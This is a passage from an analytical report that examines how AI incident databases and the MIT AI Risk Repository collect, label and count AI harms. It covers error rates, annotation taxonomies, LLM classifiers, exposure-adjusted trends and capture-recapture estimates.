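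The OECD publishes no error rate for AIM's current method. The OECD's *Event Registry data* gives figures for the software that AIM used before November 2024. Of the items that software flagged as AI incidents, 89% really were (its precision), and it found 90% of the real incidents (its recall).

The 89% precision is a poor guide to how many of AIM's entries were right, because real incidents were far more common in the test set than they are in ordinary news. The test set had 245 real examples and only 94 negative ones. At 90% recall, the software found about 220 of the real examples, so 89% precision implies that it also flagged about 27 of the negatives, or 29%. The software would have made fewer mistakes on ordinary news, because the developers had deliberately chosen negatives that resembled incidents. But if 30 out of 1,000 events in the news are genuine incidents, a false-alarm rate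 of only 3% produces about as many false entries as true ones.

The old software was much worse at labelling. It scored 76% for the level of harm and only 57% for the type of harm, which had seven categories. Charts of harm types that go back before November 2024 are unreliable until the OECD finishes reprocessing the older entries.

### One question put to both databases

The search for US chatbot cases involving self-harm in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* covered both 2024 and 2025, so it also shows how a trend would appear in each database. Users can download the AIID's whole dataset, but only 100 AIM results at a time. The researchers therefore varied the dates of their AIM searches, combined the results, and used AIM's filters to narrow them to US cases with relevant systems and harms.

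| | AIID, 2024 | AIID, 2025 | AIM, 2024 | AIM, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries | 2 | 12 | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases among them | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

AIM had more than six times as many matching entries as the AIID for 2025, but half as many individual cases. The rest of AIM's matches were duplicates or composite stories.

Counting raw entries instead of individual cases also exaggerates the trend. Matching entries rose sixfold in the AIID and almost tenfold in AIM, while individual cases tripled in both. Even the tripling is only a rough indication, because the numbers are so small. The two sets of cases aren't quite equivalent, because the AIID's six include suicidal thoughts, whereas AIM's three involved suicide, murder-suicide or self-harm.

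This subject is probably close to the worst case for AIM, because a death that leads to a lawsuit keeps returning to the news, and the software may create a new entry each time. *Whose Risks Count?* found thousands of incidents that only AIM contained, so it would be wrong to assume that 74 out of every 77 AIM entries are redundant. But a raw AIM count on a heavily reported subject needs checking by hand before it is used.

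### Labels from human annotators

A researcher who wants to know how many incidents involved racial bias, or an image classifier that failed in unfamiliar conditions, needs consistently labelled records. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, could filter AIM for incidents affecting workers but had to search the AIID by keyword. The AIID also hosts more detailed taxonomies that outside groups and its own researchers have applied.

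CSET's harm taxonomy separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm such as unequal treatment. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two annotators independently classified every incident, colleagues reviewed their work, and CSET ran random quality checks before publishing. The charts show results both for all labelled incidents and for those that meet CSET's stricter definition of AI harm. The stricter definition affects some subjects much more than others, reducing incidents in education from 15 to 6 but those in transport only from 28 to 21.

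Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the differences between annotators but couldn't remove them, partly because people bring their own cultural and personal experience to the task. Intangible harm was especially difficult because annotators often couldn't tell whether it had definitely occurred or had only been possible.

The labelling also took people a lot of time. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, fewer than one in five of the AIID's current records, and then stopped. None of the incidents added since then have these labels.

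The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy deals with the causes of incidents. According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, annotators record what the system was for, which technology it used and what technical failure led to the harm. News stories seldom identify the technology or the technical failure, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage of text that supports it. "Known" means the annotator considers the label almost certain, and "potential" means they consider it probable.

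The "known" and "potential" labels show how much of the technical detail is educated guesswork. Annotators listed a convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, as known in 47 incidents and as potential in another 39. A table that combined the two would list 86 incidents without showing that the model type was inferred in nearly half of them. Keeping the supporting passage lets another expert challenge the label later.

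By 2024 annotators had applied GMF to only 188 incidents. Self-driving cars were the most common purpose (37 incidents), followed by face recognition (24) and chatbots (18). This mix seems to reflect an earlier period of AI, so the list is not a reliable guide to current failures. GMF also doesn't suit every incident. If someone uses a deepfake to deceive voters, the system that made it may have worked perfectly, leaving no technical failure to label.

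The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) addresses abandoned or partial labelling. The AIID now prefers taxonomies that have already been applied to all relevant incidents and come from organisations that intend to keep labelling new ones. The condition is reasonable, but few organisations can meet it with human annotators alone.

### The classifier behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker

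MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to label incidents. Its creator wanted a method that could handle a growing number of incidents and reclassify old ones whenever a taxonomy changed (Mylius, 2025, *Scalable AI Incident Classification*). The tracker works from AIID reports, so it can label the bankruptcy motion only after an AIID editor has accepted it.

The version Mylius described calls a model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model summarises the reports, identifies the harms and assigns categories from MIT's risk taxonomies. In the second, it rates the severity of harm in ten categories, ranging from physical injury to loss of privacy. It is given only a structured list of harms for this second call, because Mylius found that commentary in the original articles contributed to wrong ratings. The model also writes a short justification for each decision, so people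 can investigate its mistakes.

Coverage is the obvious advantage. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports 1,600 classified incidents, nearly all of those in the AI Incident Database (AIID). The AIID's own pages show MIT labels for fewer incidents, with 560 listed as unintentional, 416 as intentional and 12 as other.

Accuracy is harder to establish. In early spot-checks, Mylius found that roughly 20% of incidents had a severity rating that differed from a human's by one or two points. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative published a more formal pilot test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents under five taxonomies, then discussed their disagreements and agreed on consensus labels. The team compared eight language models' labels with the consensus, using the agreement between the two reviewers as the benchmark.

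For ratings with a natural order, the team used a measure called quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The score weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so two ratings three levels apart count nine times as much as two ratings one level apart. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement between the two humans was only 0.31 on severity of harm and 0.56 on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

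Several models matched or beat the human standard on severity, cause and broad type of risk. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models scored below zero, which is worse than chance. The team then asked Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions. With five clarifications added to its instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the human standard on all five taxonomies. It also gave the same answer 94% of the time when the team repeated a question, compared with 69% for the least consistent model, Haiku 4.5.

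This result is tentative because the team tested the instructions on only ten incidents, so one changed answer moves an exact-match score by ten percentage points. The team also improved the instructions using those same ten incidents, so the final scores are probably higher than they would be on new ones. It plans a larger study with a separate set of incidents held back for testing.

Third, the human standard is easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose two reviewers each independently pick the correct category 80% of the time. Both will be right on only 64% of incidents, and they will agree on little more than that. If the consensus labels are correct, a model could match them on 70% of incidents and beat the reviewers' agreement rate while making more mistakes than either reviewer. A fairer test would compare both the model and a third reviewer against the same consensus labels.

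Readers of the tracker could easily miss all this. On the page for exploring individual incidents, the MIT AI Risk Initiative says that the classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But on the tracker's main page, it says that it has not yet completed a systematic validation study and that users should treat trends as indicative. The main page is the better guide, because in June the tracker was still running on an older model, Sonnet 4, and the team had not yet reclassified the full database with its improved method.

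### Human editors and automated collection compared

| | AI Incident Database | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 1.6 new records a day from May to July 2026; some events enter years late | About 23 new entries a day; the software processes events one to four days old |
| Languages | Depends on contributors, some of whom use translation tools | Depends on the outlets that Event Registry covers |
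| Consistency | Written guide, but editors use judgement and the rules change | Same procedure for every event, but a model may answer differently when asked again |
| Typical errors | Missing events, uncertain dates, gaps where no contributor is looking | Duplicates, composite stories, wrong labels |

AIM is clearly faster than the AIID, but its advantage in language coverage is less certain. The OECD describes its sources as international, and it chooses articles for the summaries partly to get a fair spread of countries. But its documentation for the old method says the 150,000 daily articles are in English, while the current description gives the same number without mentioning a language. Atherton and McGregor acknowledge that the AIID is biased towards English, and they tell editors to search local outlets and use non-English terms when feasible. *A pragmatic classification framework*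 says the two databases probably draw on many of the same sources, so a failure reported only in a small local newspaper could be missing from both.

Duplicates in AIM are easier to fix than gaps in the AIID, but AIID records need much less cleaning before use. Readers can also check the editor's work using the reports attached to those records.

The best arrangement would probably use software to find candidate reports and people to classify them. Some AIID contributors already work this way, using alerts and language models. The difficulty is having enough editors, because AIM produces entries about fourteen times as fast as the AIID has recently added records, and someone would have to read them all, including duplicates.

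## What incident counts can and cannot show

Incident counts alone can't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, even if the database has no duplicates or wrong labels. Booth (2026) writes in *Time*, citing the AI Incident Database, that reports of AI incidents rose 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024. Each use of AI may have become more likely to cause harm. But people may also have used AI more, or journalists and editors may have recorded a larger share of the harm.

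### A count as a product

These three causes multiply:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harm recorded

Exposure is the amount of AI use that could lead to harm, or the number of people affected by that use. For a self-driving car the natural unit is a mile, and for a chatbot it might be a conversation.

Self-driving cars show how a count can nearly double while the technology gets safer. A US regulator requires their operators to report certain crashes, so the share recorded should be high and fairly stable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* sets these reports against estimates of the distance driven:

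| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash reports | 537 | 1,021 | × 1.9 |
| Miles driven | About 57 million | About 187 million | × 3.3 |
| Crash reports per million miles | 9.4 | 5.4 | × 0.58 |

The 2025 mileage is the least reliable number here. The researchers estimated it by scaling up the totals announced by Waymo, the largest operator, based on the average of two estimates of Waymo's market share, 49% and 68%. Using 68% instead gives about 7.5 crash reports per million miles, which is still a fall, though a smaller one.

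News-based databases have far less data. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) found 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID from July 2014 to February 2025, whereas the regulator received 537 crash reports for 2024 alone. Most of the crashes reported to the regulator damaged only property, and newspapers rarely cover such crashes. The AIID had no self-driving incidents in 57% of the months, so a single crash that attracted reporters could look like the start of a trend.

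### From a harm to a record

A harm has to pass six filters before it appears in a database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework*. Someone has to detect it, recognise that AI was responsible, keep a record, and pass that record to someone who reports it. The curators then have to find the report and judge that it falls within their scope. The losses compound, so if each filter let through a hypothetical 70% of the harms that reached it, only about 12% would enter the database.

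Harm that is slow and thinly spread often goes undetected. The paper's example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. Nobody affected has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

Incident counts miss cases that nobody attributes to AI, and fraud figures suggest there are many. The FBI's complaint centre received about 73,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2025. About 4,400 of them mentioned AI, but about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. Many victims presumably had no way to tell whether the person they were dealing with was real.

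Whether an incident gets recorded depends on the setting. A serious car crash usually leaves a police or insurance file, while a conversation with a companion chatbot may leave no record outside the user's phone and the company's servers.

Even people who have a record of an incident often don't disclose it. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. Companies often don't disclose incidents either. In two successive years of data collected by Verizon, 87% and 96% of the recorded security incidents at large financial firms were confirmed data breaches. Attackers don't succeed that often, so the firms most likely dealt with failed attacks internally and didn't report them.

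Incident counts omit cases that appeared only in outlets or languages the curators don't follow. They also omit cases that don't meet the database's inclusion criteria, which in the AIID rule out many controversies without an identifiable victim.

An incident database is most likely to record a harm that is sudden, new and obviously connected with AI, and that happens to an English speaker with the means to complain. For example, a US chatbot might produce something shocking that goes viral and prompts a company statement. A database with many chatbot records and few credit-scoring records therefore does not show that chatbots hurt more people than credit scoring does.

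Trends within one category are safer to interpret, because a constant bias cancels out. If a database contains 1% of the cases in each of two years, twice as many records still means twice as many cases. But the share recorded is unlikely to stay constant for long. Curators change their rules and software, and journalists may stop reporting a type of scam once it becomes common.

Incident counts for recent months are usually too low because reports arrive late. Abraham and colleagues found that reports of self-driving incidents appeared an average of 170 days after the event. They correct for this by nowcasting, which uses past delays to estimate how many reports have yet to arrive. For example, if only 40% of a month's incidents have normally been reported by this point, they would multiply the current count by 2.5. This works as long as reporters and editors work at the same speed as before.

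### Workers in the news

The search for incidents affecting workers illustrates how press coverage shapes a database. Ledford found 600 US entries in AIM from January 2023 to 1 August 2024 that listed workers among those affected, supported by 6,744 news reports. In the AIID, Ledford searched 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring" and "workplace", read the matches, and kept the 57 that were about labour.

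AIM and Ledford counted different things, so AIM's higher figure for workers does not mean it found ten times as much harm to them. AIM's software marked 35% of the 600 entries as future threats, and it applied the label "workers" even to people under pressure to build AI systems. Ledford removed speculative harms and most deepfakes from the AIID set by hand.

The distribution across industries is more revealing than the totals. AIM's worker entries were concentrated in arts, entertainment and recreation, and 70% of those were future threats. The Hollywood strikes, in which AI was an issue, received heavy coverage during this period. Ledford warns that such coverage doesn't reliably reflect how exposed an industry's workers are. A policymaker who used these entries to rank industries might therefore be ranking them by press interest.

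Relevant AIID records were also hard to find. A search for "scheduling" returned six incidents, all relevant, but missed the other 51. A search for "compensation" returned 33, of which only 11 were relevant. Ledford concluded that neither database described risks to workers in enough detail or reliably enough to support comprehensive policy.

### Who answers for the harm

Incident records may be better evidence of what people do after a harm than of how often harm occurs. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 reports downloaded from the AIID in March 2025. They sorted the incidents by who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. They also looked closely at the 48 incidents that the AIID's editors had tagged as having a public response from a developer, deployer or other party.

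Richards and colleagues found that many incidents drew few or no formal responses even though a major technology company had both developed and deployed the system. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, most of which involved deepfakes, produced the greatest demand for a response and for new laws. This may be because people who can't identify a culprit turn to lawmakers instead. The researchers also found tentative evidence that harmed organisations got more substantial responses than individual users did, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post.

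The 48 incidents are only 5% of the total, but the other 95% may also have drawn responses. The editors began tagging responses in 2023, and the tag covers only formal acknowledgements that someone has submitted. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* used a much wider definition, including lawsuits, regulators' actions and denials. Its researchers could classify responses in 6,893 of 9,705 entries from the three incident databases, using one news article per entry. Their figure can overcount, because it includes promises reported in the news whether or not the company kept them.

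Richards and colleagues acknowledge that sampling bias heavily affects the AIID's statistics, so they compare similar incidents that did and didn't receive a response. These comparisons are more informative than the 5% figure, but with only 48 responses, they are better for suggesting explanations than for establishing them.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and finds increasing, intermittent and declining patterns in their shares of coverage. A declining share doesn't necessarily mean fewer incidents. If the total number of entries doubled, a theme whose share fell by a third would still have a third more entries.

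The OECD also compares AIM's entries with AI news as a whole. In November 2026 it wrote on AIM's front page that incidents seemed to be getting more media attention but had "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". This means the number of AI stories had grown even faster than the number of incidents and hazards.

The denominator is the number of news events that Event Registry, AIM's supplier, has linked to an AI concept. Journalists write more about AI than they used to, and Event Registry may have added outlets. Dividing by the denominator keeps these changes from inflating the trend. If together they doubled the number of AI stories of every kind, the share would stay the same.

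But the volume of AI news measures attention, and it can grow for reasons unrelated to how many people use AI. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 AI stories in a month concern incidents. A year later, a stock market boom has raised the total to 20,000, of which 400 concern incidents. The share has fallen from 3% to 2%, although recorded incidents have risen by a third and use may not have changed. The share would also fall if editors lost interest in harm that had become routine.

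The numerator is also a mixture, because it includes hazards. Hazards made up six of the first sixteen entries on the OECD's page on 12 November 2026, including Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data centre components. A count that combines such entries with frauds and data breaches is a fair indicator of public concern about AI but a poor measure of harm.

A measure of AI use would be a better denominator. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* reports that the share of firms using AI in OECD countries rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. This measure is still crude, because a firm that occasionally consults a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated its customer service.

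### Adjusting for exposure: chatbots and self-harm

*A pragmatic classification framework* attempts a proper adjustment for one type of harm. The researchers wanted to know how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. The few matching records in the AIID and AIM couldn't answer this, so the researchers built an estimate from other sources:

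1. They took the number of weekly ChatGPT users, assumed that 18% were in the US, and scaled the result up to all chatbots using ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave about 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Applying this to every chatbot gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
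3. From OpenAI's test results, they estimated that ChatGPT had responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these rates to every chatbot gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harmful conversations therefore rose by a factor of about 1.67 while exposure tripled:

change in harm per exposure = (4 / 2.4) / (12 / 4) ≈ 0.56

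A conversation of this kind was a little more than half as likely to be harmful in 2025 as in 2024. (The paper prints the division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its answer of 0.55 is about right.) The researchers classify the trend as "Mitigating", their term for rising exposure with falling harm per exposure. The name is easy to misread, because the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million.

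#### How much rests on OpenAI's figures

Almost all of the improvement comes from the third step. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the rate of bad responses, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that rate, which was 60% for 2024 and averaged 33% for 2025. The user numbers affect the result only by giving more weight to the busier months late in 2025. The conclusion that chatbots became safer therefore comes from OpenAI's findings about its own models, which the researchers applied to other companies' models.

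OpenAI stood to benefit from a good result. It also ran the tests on conversations it called "challenging", so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, and the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are probably too high as well. The relative improvement could still be right if the models improved about as much on easier conversations.

The assumption that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT is easier to test. ChatGPT's share of traffic had fallen to about 60% by the end of 2025, and Google had published no comparable data for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. If no other company had improved at all, the overall rate of bad responses in the last three months of 2025 would be about 29% (60% of 8% plus 40% of 60%) rather than 8%. That is still less than half the 60% assumed for 2024, so the trend is downward even under this pessimistic assumption.

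It may not hold for every group of users. Most of the high-profile suicides involved teenagers, who are heavy users of character chatbots designed to be agreeable and engaging. Character AI, the largest such platform, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Conversations there could have become more dangerous without changing the average much, because ChatGPT dominates it.

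The 0.15% figure is also a single measurement from October 2025, which the researchers applied as far back as January 2024. If a smaller share of people confided in chatbots in 2024, exposure more than tripled, and harmful conversations increased by more than two thirds. The estimate of harm per exposure would hardly change, because the harm and exposure estimates both use the same percentage.

Comparing whole years also hides what happened within them. Under the study's assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). So the weekly number was slightly lower at the end, even though the yearly total had risen. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and reversal within a period.

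#### What the 58.6% means

The researchers expressed their uncertainty by assuming that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values from these ranges and classified each result. The resulting weights were 58.6% for "Mitigating", 31.6% for "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "Escalating", which means that harm per exposure rises while exposure grows or holds steady.

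The 58.6% is lower than the share of draws that came out as "Mitigating" because the method moves weight to "Unclassifiable" when the draws disagree about the direction of a trend. Without this adjustment, the paper's formula gives "Mitigating" about 82%. Both numbers depend on error factors that the researchers chose by judgement, and the draws treat harm and exposure as independent even though one was calculated from the other. The 58.6% is best read as a cautious score rather than the probability that chatbots became safer.

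#### Where no company publishes the numbers

The researchers judged three of the paper's other four examples unclassifiable: AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and investment scams using deepfakes. Declining to classify them seems right. Deliberate harm is especially hard to adjust for exposure, because attackers don't disclose how many people they have targeted. For facial recognition, the researchers could say only that between 20% and 41% of US jurisdictions were using it in 2024.

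Abraham and colleagues tried to find a denominator for deepfakes. They counted the stars, a kind of public bookmark, that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight major open-source deepfake projects, and halved the weight of each star every 24 months. This measures programmers' interest in the software, but it doesn't count scammers who pay for a commercial service.

They also used the number of Google searches for "deepfake" to remove the part of the trend that might be due to media attention. This could remove real harm too. If a wave of scams leads worried people to search for the word, the adjustment will remove part of the wave as if it were publicity.

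Abraham and colleagues concluded that such models cannot adequately determine risk on their own. They propose that experts use the results to decide which of six phases a type of incident has reached, from no known cases to rare and under control. This makes the judgement visible, but it also makes the wording very important. In early 2026, an AIID blog post described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud on an industrial scale.

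### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

Overlap between two databases offers another way to estimate what is missing. The method is called capture–recapture, because biologists use it to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later see how many of a second catch are marked. If one database has *n*₁ incidents, another has *n*₂, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is:

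N = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If the second database is a fair sample of all incidents, the proportion of its entries that also appear in the first (*m*/*n*₂) should match the proportion of all incidents that appear in the first (*n*₁/N). Rearranging gives the formula.

The method has trouble with AI incidents because it depends on a fair sample. The numbers below are invented. Both columns assume 1,000 actual incidents, of which one database holds 200 and the other 300.

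| | Databases sample all incidents independently | Databases sample only what the press reported |
|---|---|---|
| Real incidents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Incidents either database could find | 1,000 | 400 |
| In the first database (*n*₁) | 200 | 200 |
| In the second database (*n*₂) | 300 | 300 |
| In both (*m*) | 60 | 150 |
| Estimated total (N) | 1,000 | 400 |

In the right-hand column, the first database holds half of the 400 reported incidents and the second holds three quarters, so 150 appear in both by chance. The formula therefore estimates 400 incidents, which is the number that reached the press, and misses the 600 that never did. With real news, the estimate would tend to be even lower, because both databases are more likely to include the most widely covered stories. Adding AIAAIC as a third list wouldn't solve this, because its entries are also based largely on news.

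Poor matching, by contrast, makes the estimate too high. If analysts failed to recognise 50 of the 150 shared incidents because the two records had different titles and dates, the formula would give 600 instead of 400. Duplicates in AIM would also inflate the second count. Analysts should therefore match the records carefully before treating the result as a minimum.

A list of incidents compiled independently of news coverage would help more than another news database. The OECD plans to expand AIM to include court rulings, decisions by supervisory authorities and direct submissions. If it labels each entry's source, researchers could compare the court cases with the news stories to better estimate how much the press misses. The estimate would probably still be too low, because lawsuits attract reporters and many harmed people never go to court.

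## How published risks are collected into a catalogue

The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks described in publications, whether or not those risks have caused harm. Its curators look for frameworks, meaning documents that sort AI risks into categories, and copy each risk into a database. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) explains the method.

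The number of entries in a catalogue depends on how much people have written about AI risk and how finely they have divided the subject. It is not a count of separate dangers, and a risk with many entries isn't necessarily likely or severe.

### Finding the frameworks

The curators registered their plan in advance and ran their searches on 4 April 2024. They searched Scopus, a large index of academic literature, and seven preprint servers, which host papers posted before peer review. To match, a document had to mention AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The curators also followed citations and asked experts, which brought the total to 17,288 records.

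Two people screened the titles and abstracts using ASReview, a program that learns from each decision and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. They read 7,945 records and left the other 9,343 unread. The rule for stopping had four conditions:

- they had screened at least twice the estimated number of relevant records
- they had screened more than 10% of the total
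- none of the last 50 records was relevant
- all the key papers they already knew about had turned up

One of the four key papers hadn't turned up because it was several thousand places further down the queue, which the curators attribute to a bug. After they switched to a different model, the paper appeared within the first two records. The check caught this omission, but it could only catch papers the curators already knew to look for. The unread records may still contain a framework they don't know about, although the search through citations gave them another chance to find it.

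Before starting, the two screeners assessed the same 23 randomly chosen records and agreed on 21 (91%). This test mostly measured whether they rejected the same irrelevant papers, because only about one record in 400 turned out to be eligible and a random 23 would usually contain none. One person then read in full the 91 documents that passed screening. A second person checked 10% of them, about nine, and agreed every time.

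| How the curators found the framework | Number included |
|---|---|
| Database search, April 2024 | 21 |
| References and citations of included documents | 13 |
| Expert suggestions during the original review | 9 |
| Suggestions from May 2024 to March 2025 | 22 (of 44 suggested) |
| Suggestions from March to December 2025 | 9 (of 78 suggested) |

Forty of the 74 documents came from suggestions, including all those added since the first version. The suggestions come from authors already in the repository, other experts and a public form. This keeps a catalogue current with little effort, but it favours work that people in touch with the project have heard of.

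The curators also excluded documents not written in English and those about a single sector, place or type of risk. They added the rule against documents on a single type of risk after registering their plan. These criteria would exclude a detailed taxonomy of failures in medical AI, so the repository can have the least detail on the topics that specialists have studied most carefully. Slattery and colleagues recommend that people with a narrow interest use the specialist taxonomies instead.

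### From a sentence to a row

Five people copied the risks into the database, keeping the original wording as far as possible so that readers could see what the authors had claimed. They also recorded the larger category each risk belonged to.

One of the sources is a 2024 paper by Cui and colleagues on the risks of large language models (LLMs). They warn that the toolchain, the software developers use to build a model, is complex and "could bring threats to the developed LLM". This warning becomes a row in the repository, and the curators then classify that row in two ways.

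The causal taxonomy classifies how a risk arises:

- **Entity:** a human, an AI system, or other
- **Intent:** intentional, unintentional, or other
- **Timing:** before deployment, after deployment, or other

The entity for the toolchain risk is "other", because the sentence doesn't specify whether a human or an AI system would exploit the weakness. Its intent would also be "other", because Cui and colleagues don't mention anyone's purpose. Timing is less obvious, because developers use the toolchain before deployment but an attacker might exploit the weakness long afterwards.

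The domain taxonomy classifies risks by the kind of danger, using seven domains divided into 24 subdomains. The toolchain risk belongs in the subdomain "AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks", under the privacy and security domain.

The causal labels depend heavily on how an author phrased the risk. If another paper described hackers tampering with the same toolchain, the curators would label its row human and intentional, like most rows in this subdomain. They chose this approach to record what authors wrote without guessing what they meant, but anyone who filters the database for human-caused risks will miss the existing toolchain row.

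#### Two borrowed taxonomies

The curators built both taxonomies using best-fit framework synthesis, a method in which researchers take an existing framework, try to sort their material into it, and change it wherever something doesn't fit. They repeat this until everything relevant has a place.

The causal taxonomy started from a 2016 paper by Roman Yampolskiy, whose list of AI failures also helped start the AI Incident Database. Yampolskiy asked whether an AI system became dangerous before or after deployment, and whether the cause was external or internal. Coders found "cause" too broad and replaced it with "actor". An outside expert then objected that a tool isn't an actor, any more than a gun is, so "actor" became "entity".

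The domain taxonomy began as a 2022 classification of language model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. That classification had six areas and did not cover several common concerns, including technical failures, attacks on AI systems and races between developers. The curators added a seventh domain for safety and failures, and several new subdomains. After three rounds they had 23 subdomains. They later added a 24th for multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with each other, so the figure of 23 beside the Air Canada incident's labels is the older count.

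The numbering has also changed. In the paper, 4.2 is cyberattacks and weapons and 4.3 is fraud, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative reverses them on its website. Anyone who combines data from the two sources by number alone will mix up the two categories.

Slattery and colleagues report no measure of agreement for these classifications. A single reviewer coded each risk and discussed difficult ones with the team. In the first version, one author did nearly all the domain coding. The team acknowledges that having two people extract and code each risk would reduce errors, and that it hasn't tested whether outsiders can use the taxonomies reliably. The lack of a test is a weakness, because in the pilot test of MIT's AI Incident Tracker, two qualified reviewers often chose different labels for the same incident. Readers can still use the source text in each row to challenge its label.

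### What the 1,725 risks are

Many of the 1,725 rows repeat a danger described in other documents. Even one document can produce overlapping rows, because the curators count both categories and their subcategories. For example, "Privacy risks" and "compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" are separate entries.

Some of the documents also overlap, including three papers that Weidinger and colleagues published in successive years and two editions of the International AI Safety Report. A risk repeated in a new edition gets another row in the catalogue, even without new evidence for it.

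The curators left 87 other entries out of the causal coding because they didn't meet the curators' own definition of a risk, including one that read only "Governance - Regulation". They left out another 136 because they had too little detail. All of these still count towards the total of 1,725. Two of the 74 documents contained no risks that the curators could extract.

The repository's growth shows how much the total depends on the style of the sources. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), it has had four versions:

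| Version | Frameworks added | Risks added |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 43 | About 770 |
| December 2024 | 13 | About 300 |
| April 2025 | 9 | About 600 |
| December 2025 | 9 | About 200 |

Nine frameworks added about 600 risks in April 2025, but another nine added only about 200 in December. The world didn't become three times as dangerous in April; some authors simply write longer lists. (The additions sum to about 1,870, which is more than the current total, so they are only a rough guide.)

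The sources also vary in quality. Only 25 of the 74 are peer-reviewed journal articles, and 32 don't explain in any detail how they compiled their lists. Some are based on real cases, including the taxonomy that Li and colleagues built from records in two of the incident databases. The repository is therefore not fully independent of those databases, because a harm recorded in them can also enter the repository as a published risk.

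#### Which risks get the most attention

| Domain | Share of classified risks | Share of documents mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 19% | 77% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 67% |
| Human–computer interaction | 7% | 52% |
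| Misinformation | 5% | 47% |

The last column is a better measure of how widespread a concern is, because one long document can't inflate it. Multi-agent risks and false or misleading information each make up about 3% of the risks, but 37% of documents mention false or misleading information and only 7% mention multi-agent risks. Many of the multi-agent rows come from a few documents that discuss those risks at length.

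Among the subdomains, unfair discrimination appears in the most documents (63%), followed by cyberattacks and weapons (60%). AI welfare, the risk that people will mistreat AI systems capable of suffering, appears in just two documents. The curators put each risk in a single subdomain, which affects these shares. For example, AI-generated disinformation could count as both misinformation and misuse, but it adds to only one.

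The average document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers more than 20. This is the best argument for having the repository. A company that bases its safety review on one published framework will probably overlook many concerns that other authors have raised. The combined list gives it a longer checklist, which is useful even if the row counts aren't meaningful.

The counts can mislead people who treat them as measurements of how frequent or severe the risks are. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it, but Slattery and colleagues say that the right balance depends on evidence about frequency and severity that they didn't collect. They are less careful when they suggest that regulators could use training requirements to address the risks caused by humans, which make up a little over a third of the total. About 60% of those risks are intentional, and training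 would do little to stop people who misuse AI deliberately, such as fraudsters.

### Asking experts how bad the risks are

The curators asked experts to judge the severity of the risks because that information was missing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025. It recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

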